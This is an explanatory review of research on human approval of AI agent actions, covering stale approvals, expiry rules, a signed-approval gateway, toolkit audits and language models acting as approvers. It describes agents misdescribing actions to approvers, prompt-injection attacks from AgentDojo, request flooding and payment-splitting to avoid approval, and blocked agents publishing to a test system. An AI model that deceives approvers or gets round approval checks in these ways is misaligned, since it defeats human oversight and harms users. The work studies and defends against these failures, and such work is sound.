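*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a web page changes while an agent is deciding what to do. It tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The displayed price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent decides, and the agent buys the ticket anyway. All ten agents failed on changing data like this and on pages with a time limit. Three of them coped with pop-ups and shifting layouts because they select a page element by its identity instead of clicking at a fixed position.

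Jiang and colleagues then took one of the agents that had failed every test and made it monitor the page and check it immediately before each click. If the page had changed, the agent stopped and alerted the user. Page changes had misled the unprotected agent in all 14 cases but misled the protected one in none, over ten runs of each case. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click and added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

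The monitor, though, looks for changes to the page rather than a broken condition, so a rotating advertisement can stop the agent as easily as a higher price. Every stop means another message for the user. Comparing the current price with $600 would avoid most of these false alarms, but somebody has to write that comparison for each kind of task. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that browsers could accept a precondition with an action and perform the action only if the precondition still holds, which would close the remaining gap between the check and the action.

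Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at longer tasks, in which an agent reads something with one tool and acts on it with another. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They judged by hand that 56 of these could go wrong if something changed between the two steps.

The paper tests three defenses, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the plans the agent made. Merging two tools into one, so that the model no longer paused between them, shortened the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

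With all three defenses in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That is a difference of about three runs in a set of 66 tasks, which is weak evidence that the combination helps. The evidence for the shorter gap is stronger. Merging tools can't shorten the hours an approver takes to answer, but once they approve, a merged tool can check the running version and deploy in one operation.

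### How long an approval stays valid

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly approvals go out of date in simulations of five self-adjusting systems, such as a sensor network and a service that distributes computing jobs. A fixed rule approved actions, then checked the approved actions again eight simulated steps later. The second check rejected 3.4% to 24.7% of them, depending on the system.

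Waiting longer didn't always change many more verdicts. In one system, the share of verdicts that had changed, including refusals that would now be approvals, rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In two others, almost half had changed after one step, and the share moved little after that. The formula above gives the chance that a condition has changed at least once, but a condition can also change back. If it flips equally often in both directions, the chance of finding it different levels off at 50%. A deployed fix usually stays deployed, so the formula is the better guide for version 1.2.3.

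Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval its own lifetime:

`lifetime = distance from the limit / recent speed of change`

In the sensor network, an action is acceptable while no more than 10% of messages are lost. If the loss is now 6% and has recently changed by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. At 9%, it lasts one step. Setting approval lengths this way reduced the share of approvals that had expired by the time they were used to between 0% and 1.8%.

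The adjustable lifetime was compared with a fixed deadline only in the sensor network. The fixed deadline lowered the system's average score from −960 to −1,200 because it also discarded approvals that were still good. The adjustable lifetime left the score unchanged.

These are simulations, the approver in the main experiment was a rule instead of a person, and the method can't anticipate sudden changes such as an urgent fix. Nothing in the history of a version number would have predicted 1.2.4. For a deployment, reacting to an event therefore works better than forecasting it. As soon as somebody deploys a new version, the software can cancel every waiting request that assumed the old one.

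Shraga and colleagues also measure an approval's age from when the software observed the facts, not from when the approval was given, and chat requests need the same rule. When the approver clicks on Tuesday afternoon, the information behind the approval is already 23 hours old.

### Expiry, checks and asking again

An expiry time is easy to build and covers changes that nobody anticipated, but it depends only on how much time has passed. A check at execution tests actual conditions, but only those that somebody listed. Asking the approver again can cover anything a person might notice, but it adds another request.

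In a hypothetical month with 100 requests, 30 wait longer than an hour. Relevant conditions change while six of those 30 are waiting and while one of the other 70 is. The software's checks cover five of the seven changes.

| Safeguard | Further requests | Outdated actions that still run |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after one hour | Up to 30 | 1 |
| Check at execution | Up to 5 | 2 |
| Second confirmation for every action | 100 | Those the approver fails to notice |

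Asking for a second confirmation is the worst option because it doubles the requests sent to people who already approve too readily, as with Claude Code. It also gives them no new information unless the software has rechecked the facts. If the software checks first and asks only when something has changed, it sends few requests, and the new card can start with the difference: "Deploy 1.2.3, replacing 1.2.4. This removes the fix from 02:10 today."

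The software could instead update the waiting card as the facts change, which adds no new requests. But an approver might read the old text and click just after the new text appears. Each version would need its own identifier, and the software should reject a click that carries an old one.

Deciding which facts to check is harder than checking them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that approves an invoice payment before the company blocks the supplier. The amount, the account and the agent's permissions stay the same. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a numbered version of the task's data, so blocking the supplier invalidates the approval. Each approval also has an expiry time and works only once. How often people have to approve again depends on how much the task's data includes. If it covers the whole supplier database,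 correcting a phone number could invalidate the approval, much as a change to an unrelated server can invalidate a Terraform plan. If it leaves out the list of blocked suppliers, the payment to the blocked supplier goes through.

Software must also check that a single approval is both live and for the current version. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket that somebody approves at version 7. The ticket changes, and somebody approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current version can pass the ticket, because the first approval is live and the second matches, even though no live approval covers version 8. GitHub had a related weakness until 2023, when it stopped adding up approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same code.

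For the deployment agent, checking the running version should catch most stale approvals. An expiry of a few hours should cover anything the check misses, such as a colleague's message that customers are in the middle of a sale. A request to post a weekly summary probably needs neither the check nor the expiry.

### When nobody answers

Once a request has a deadline, the software needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. In Chat SDK's sample, a request that times out is returned as not approved, so the deployment doesn't happen. As with n8n's Wait node, this works only if the next step checks for approval. Code that deploys unless the request was denied will also deploy when the approver is on holiday and doesn't answer.

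If an action needs approval, silence should not count as consent, because it may only mean that nobody has looked at the request. Otherwise an attacker, or an agent working from a bad instruction, could get an action approved by asking at night, when the people who would refuse are asleep.

Silence isn't a refusal either, because nobody has considered the action and rejected it. After a timeout, the agent can reasonably ask again when somebody is available, with current facts on the card. Chat SDK removes the buttons from the old card when a request expires, so nobody can answer it by accident. The software should still reject late clicks, in case someone's screen is out of date.

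Doing nothing can be harmful too. If the agent had asked at two in the morning to deploy the urgent fix, an unanswered request would have left the fault in place until the office opened. Shraga and colleagues argue that doing nothing isn't safe by default in automatic systems, and that every approval needs a justified fallback as well as an expiry rule. For an urgent request, the first fallback should be another person, such as whoever is on call that night. If that person doesn't answer either, the agent can take a smaller step that the team has approved in advance and can easily undo, such as switching off the faulty feature.

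Santos-Grueiro's coding agents had such a fallback. Their release instructions named a test system that they had separate permission to publish to. After the protected service blocked them from publishing to the live system, they published to the test system in 11 of 12 cases.

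## Agent Step-Up: an approval signed outside the chat

In the deployment example, the agent's software posts the card, receives the click and runs the action. An attacker who controls that software can skip the approval, even if Slack signs its callbacks. Agent Step-Up, a prototype that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, moves these jobs to a separate program on another computer. That program writes the approval request from the waiting tool call and sends it to the approver's phone. The phone signs the approval, and the program then runs the call.

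Kodathala and colleagues designed Agent Step-Up to pass their two-part test, which requires that a compromised agent can't produce the approval and that the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They count everything the agent can reach as part of the agent, including its computer, its saved credentials and every channel where it can post. Even a passkey therefore fails if it is stored on the agent's computer. Logins have the same problem when a thief's fake page collects both a password and a one-time code, because the thief has to beat only one check.

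### The rule for payments

The idea of committing to an exact action comes from European payment law, which calls it dynamic linking. For remote payments, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires that the bank tell the customer the amount and the payee, and that the code approving the payment be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working, so a code for paying €50 to a bookshop can't authorize €500 to somebody else.

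A code protects only the details used to generate it. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires a code specific to the total and the payees, so the code could still be valid if the same total were divided differently among them.

An amount and a payee aren't enough to describe many agent actions. In an email, for example, the important detail may be an extra recipient. When Kodathala and colleagues showed a simulated approver only the payee and the amount, it let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% when the request showed the whole action.

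### How a passkey can sign an action

When someone logs in with a passkey, the website sends a random value called a challenge. The phone signs it together with the site's address, using a private key that the site never receives, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. Agent Step-Up uses the same procedure but calculates the challenge from the action. In simplified form:

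`challenge = SHA-256(action digest, approval number, one-time random value, digest of any standing permission)`

The signature is then valid for one action and one request, and an ordinary passkey can produce it.

Slack and the app's developer share the same signing secret, so an outsider can't tell from a Slack signature which of them made it. Only the approver has the passkey's private key, so an auditor with the public key can check an approval without trusting the company that stored it.

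The phone doesn't display the challenge, though, and the approver couldn't interpret a digest anyway. The approver sees only what the web page shows, so the page has to describe the action accurately.

### One signed deployment

Applied to version 1.2.3, the procedure would work like this:

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, the separate program. The agent has a token for its session with the gateway and nothing else.
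2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form that lists the tool, every input, everything the action affects, the user, the session and an expiry time.
3. It computes the digest of that form and applies fixed rules to decide whether to run the call, refuse it or ask a person.
4. If a person must decide, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. It sends the approval page directly to the approver's phone, with a message that its own code has built from the stored call.
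6. The approver unlocks the passkey and the phone signs. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has sent different inputs this time, nothing runs.

The standard form always puts fields in the same order, because `{"service":"billing","version":"1.2.3"}` and the same two fields in the opposite order mean the same thing but have different digests. The gateway also writes file locations in full, refuses any input that the tool's description doesn't list, and allows only one amount per call.

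The message's title names every recipient or account that the action affects, and the gateway makes invisible characters visible. Names that the agent chose for its inputs appear in a separate section so that approvers don't mistake them for the gateway's labels. The agent may add an explanation, but it stays collapsed under a label marking it as untrusted.

An approver can also tick "allow similar", which creates a standing permission for one tool in one session, with a limited number of uses. Recipients, accounts and file locations stay fixed. The amount can vary up to a cap, and so can some of the free text. These limits are stricter than those of OpenClaw's "allow always" or most of Claude Code's allow rules.

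A "yes" typed in the agent's own channel has none of this, and asking twice doesn't help. In one *Agents of Chaos* case that Kodathala and colleagues cite, an agent double-checked before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, who wasn't the agent's owner.

### Ten agent toolkits

Kodathala and colleagues also examined how ten existing toolkits for building agents handle approval. They ran nine with a stand-in for the language model and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no approval step.

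They could measure binding in eight toolkits. Three always ran what the approver had approved. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, rejects a resumed run if its inputs differ from the approved ones. Google's ADK resisted changes by whoever resumed the run, but not by someone able to edit its saved sessions. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the inputs could change after approval and the toolkits ran the new ones. The missing check is the comparison in the last step of the deployment above.

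In five toolkits, restoring an earlier saved state could make one approval run an action twice, because the approval had no one-time number or expiry of its own. Kodathala and colleagues could test flooding in seven toolkits. None of the seven limited the number of waiting requests, and five accepted 20 from a single model step. As far as they could tell from the documented interfaces, no toolkit produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

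These are defaults, and a careful developer can fix several of them. Kodathala and colleagues did not run Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so the audit provides little evidence about the agents most programmers use.

They also judged that the agent can reach the approval in every toolkit with an approval step, because the code that receives the answer runs alongside the agent. That conclusion follows from their definition, which assumes an attacker who controls the whole program. Hostile text in a document usually misleads only the model, so ordinary code that checks Slack's signature and an approver list still works. A separate gateway is more useful if the agent can run arbitrary commands, because the agent can then change that code.

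### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. In their model, the attacker chooses every tool call and sees everything the gateway sends back, over an unlimited number of sessions. Tamarin proved that a stored call runs only if the approver's phone signed it, and at most once. It also proved that the approver really approved that action, but only under three assumptions:

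- The approver decides from the gateway's description and not from the agent's explanation.
- Nobody else can register a passkey in the approver's name. The gateway requires a one-time code, delivered separately, before it accepts a person's first passkey.
- The page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

When the team removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. It also found the expected attacks on weaker designs, including the typed "yes". All 53 statements the team tested came out as predicted.

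A company can enforce the assumptions about registration and the page, but no proof can settle the assumption about the approver, because it concerns human behavior.

### False descriptions

To test what the message contributes, the team used 609 pairs of a task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its user's task. In each test, the agent described the action the user wanted but requested the attacker's action.

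When the agent wrote the request, 54% of the attacks succeeded (95% interval 42% to 65%). With Agent Step-Up, 3% did (0% to 11%), all of them actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking anyone, such as fetching a web page.

The approver in this comparison was a program that checked the whole message against the one the gateway would have written for the user's task. No person could match that, so the set-up nearly guarantees the 3%. A second simulated approver treated whatever the agent wrote as true.

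| How the request reached the approver | Attacks that succeeded when the approver compared it with the task | Attacks that succeeded when the approver trusted the agent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Description written by the agent | 54% | 54% |
| One-time code | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Gateway's message, shown on the agent's computer | 3% | 54% |
| Agent Step-Up | 3% | 54% |
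| Agent Step-Up without the agent's explanation | 3% | 5% |

Signing approvals outside the chat achieves nothing if the approver trusts the agent and the approval screen shows the agent's explanation. Leaving the explanation out seems the better default, since a truthful one rarely adds much to an accurate description of the call.

In a separate set of scripted attacks, Agent Step-Up's binding stopped every attempt to change or reuse an approved action. These attacks always succeeded when an approval covered only a session. Kodathala and colleagues expected Agent Step-Up to stop them because its gateway runs only the stored call.

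### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies the user's exact request and asked them to approve or refuse one action. The test used 23 harmful actions and 11 "near misses", which were harmless but looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw the actions both as the agent described them and as the gateway described them, and made several decisions on each.

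The models caught 30% of the harmful actions when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's message, and every model did better with the gateway's message. In one example, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it based on the gateway's message, which listed both recipients.

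The 30% is a poor measure of the models' judgement, because some of the agent's descriptions contained no trace of the harm. One was identical to the description of a harmless action, so no approver could have told the two apart. The result shows that approvers need accurate information, and that these models use it when they have it.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the gateway's message, and none when they saw the agent's description instead. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, since 88 of the 103 objected to placeholder text that the team had put in emails and files to avoid real content. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of the harmful actions even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

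Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to these models, but it did affect the simulated approver who trusted the explanation. The models had an easier task than auto mode because each user request was precise. Auto mode did badly on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, and a more accurate description of the action wouldn't tell a model what the user meant.

### Where the design doesn't help

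No people took part in these experiments. Kodathala and colleagues chose how often their simulated approvers would overlook a difference, for example 20% of the time for a small change to an email address. They say the results aren't evidence about human behavior.

Earlier studies suggest that a truthful message would help people much less than it helped the simulated approvers. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view, and Hossain and colleagues' reviewers did only somewhat better when shown the exact inputs than when shown a short description. Those descriptions weren't lies, so the benefit might be larger when an agent deceives the approver, but neither study suggests a fall to 3%.

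Without limits on requests, flooding still succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences. The gateway allows one waiting request per session, merges identical ones and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, flooding succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. Someone who overlooks one bad request in five, independently each time, has a 49% chance of accepting at least one of three bad requests. A lockout after a single refusal would cut that to 20%, but it would also stop the agent whenever an approver turned down something harmless.

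The phone made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared Agent Step-Up with a version that showed the gateway's message on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature. The two versions had the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed only because the simpler version had no "allow similar" option.

The experiments couldn't have shown a benefit, because the simulated attackers never interfered with the computer's display. A phone helps when attackers do interfere with the display, and the signature helps if the company later has to prove to someone else who approved what. A team with neither concern could probably get most of the protection from a trusted confirmation window, which is cheaper and easier to use.

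The "allow similar" option reduced the rate of one kind of attack from 20% to zero for an approver who read requests reasonably well, since later requests had to match the permission exactly. For a careless approver, who accepted 30% of requests unread, the rate of the same attack rose from 30% to 70%, because ticking the option once without reading the request also approved everything that followed.

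An approver can also accept a request that is accurate but harmful. The design leaves this out of scope, though it may be the most common failure. In the invoice example, the gateway would describe the email correctly and the approver would still see no reason to refuse it. The standard form also does not include a digest of a file's contents, as far as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, so OpenClaw's changing script could remain a problem here.

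The gateway protects only actions that pass through it and that its rules send to a person for approval. With no limit on total spending, the simulated agent could avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. A limit of five actions or $200 in ten minutes stopped this.

Kodathala and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defense, and each scripted attack used a single technique. An attacker who tried everything might find a weakness the researchers didn't think of.

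### Microsoft's design

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes a similar design. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the specification, accepted in June 2026, ties each approval to a digest of the complete action, allows each approval to be used only once and blocks the action if any check fails. It also does not let a language model act as the human approver. They found it the strongest of the existing designs they tested, and it stopped every attempt to change an action after approval.

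Microsoft's toolkit leaves more to whoever installs it. The application decides what the approver sees and where, and the approver signs nothing. The toolkit also accepted 50 waiting requests without giving a warning. It has a small fault in how it writes some decimal numbers, which differs from the standard form, so a checker in another programming language could compute a different digest and refuse a valid approval.

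Microsoft's older tutorial, *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, shows why the message matters as much as the digest. One of its rules sends all money transfers to the treasury and compliance teams. The sample request for Slack or Teams includes the name of the rule, the action "transfer" and the approvers, but neither the amount nor the recipient. An approver would have to look those up or guess. Its defaults are safe, though. If nobody answers within five minutes, or something breaks, the software refuses the transfer.

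### Approval on another device

A standard for asking people for approval on a second device existed before these agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes how an application can request approval without opening a login page. For example, a customer at a petrol pump or a bank teller's desk can approve a request on their phone. The application contacts the login provider, which asks the customer and, if they approve, gives the application a token, a credential that allows it to go ahead.

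CIBA meets the first part of Kodathala and colleagues' test reasonably well, because the answer travels between the phone and the login provider and the agent can't write it. It meets the second part less well, because the token grants a type of access, such as permission to trade shares, and contains no customer signature over a particular trade. An extension can add the transaction details, but they still come from the application requesting approval.

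The standard also has an optional message of a few characters that both devices display, so the customer can see that the phone and the pump are dealing with the same purchase, much as in number matching. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a guide from a login company, uses this message to ask the approval question. In its sample code, the agent's application asks whether the user wants to call a tool and includes one of the tool's inputs. Ordinary code writes the question, which is better than leaving it to the model, but anyone who takes over the application can change what the user reads.

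CIBA has one protection against flooding that Agent Step-Up lacks. A login provider can require a secret code from the customer before it sends any request to their phone, and the application is not allowed to store the code. This works at a petrol pump, where the customer is present, but an agent working with no user present has nobody to ask for the code.

| Design | Who writes the request | What the approval covers | What remains as evidence |
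|---|---|---|---|
| Typed "yes" | The agent | Whatever the model takes it to mean | Chat messages |
| CIBA | The requesting application | A type of access, with optional details | The login provider's records |
| Microsoft | The application that uses the toolkit | One exact action, once | A log that reveals later changes |
| Agent Step-Up | The gateway | One exact action, once | The approver's signature and a similar log |

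Others are working on the same idea. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person signs a general mandate with a passkey. The agent does routine work under that mandate, but each riskier action needs a new signature on the exact action. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes an internet standard for signed approvals that can require several approvers. Every signature must include the same attempt number, so nobody can combine signatures from separate requests. GitHub had to prevent the same problem in code reviews.

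Kodathala and colleagues designed Agent Step-Up for one user who approves their own agent's actions. A 30-member Slack channel would also need rules about who may sign, including whether the person who set the task can. The request could still appear in the channel with a link to the signing page, much as it does with Teleport's regular plugin.

Schrock also states that a receipt shows only that a registered key signed an action. It doesn't prove that the person understood the action, that the action was safe or that it ever ran. It also doesn't prove who held the key, since that depends on whoever keeps the register.

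### When the facts change after the signature

None of these signatures protects against changed preconditions. If a colleague deployed version 1.2.4 overnight, the gateway will still deploy 1.2.3, the version the approver signed.

Agent Step-Up does cover a few outside facts. For instance, if somebody redirects a file shortcut after approval, the gateway doesn't follow it to the new location. Schrock's draft covers policy changes by including a digest of the company's approval policy, so a signature given under old rules doesn't count under new ones.

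Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the missing step, which is to check just before acting that the facts behind an approval still hold. In their example, the approver reviews a quiz for a student, and the software records that nobody has attempted or published it yet. The approval lasts 15 minutes. Before acting, the software checks each recorded fact again. If one has changed, it stops and prepares a new request instead of relying on the old approval.

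Agent Step-Up's gateway would be a good place for such a check, because every approved call passes through it just before it runs. The standard form for the deployment could include "replaces 1.2.2" as an input, so that the approver would see it and the signature would cover it. The gateway would then compare that version with the running one before deploying. It would need access to the live system and a suitable check for every kind of action.
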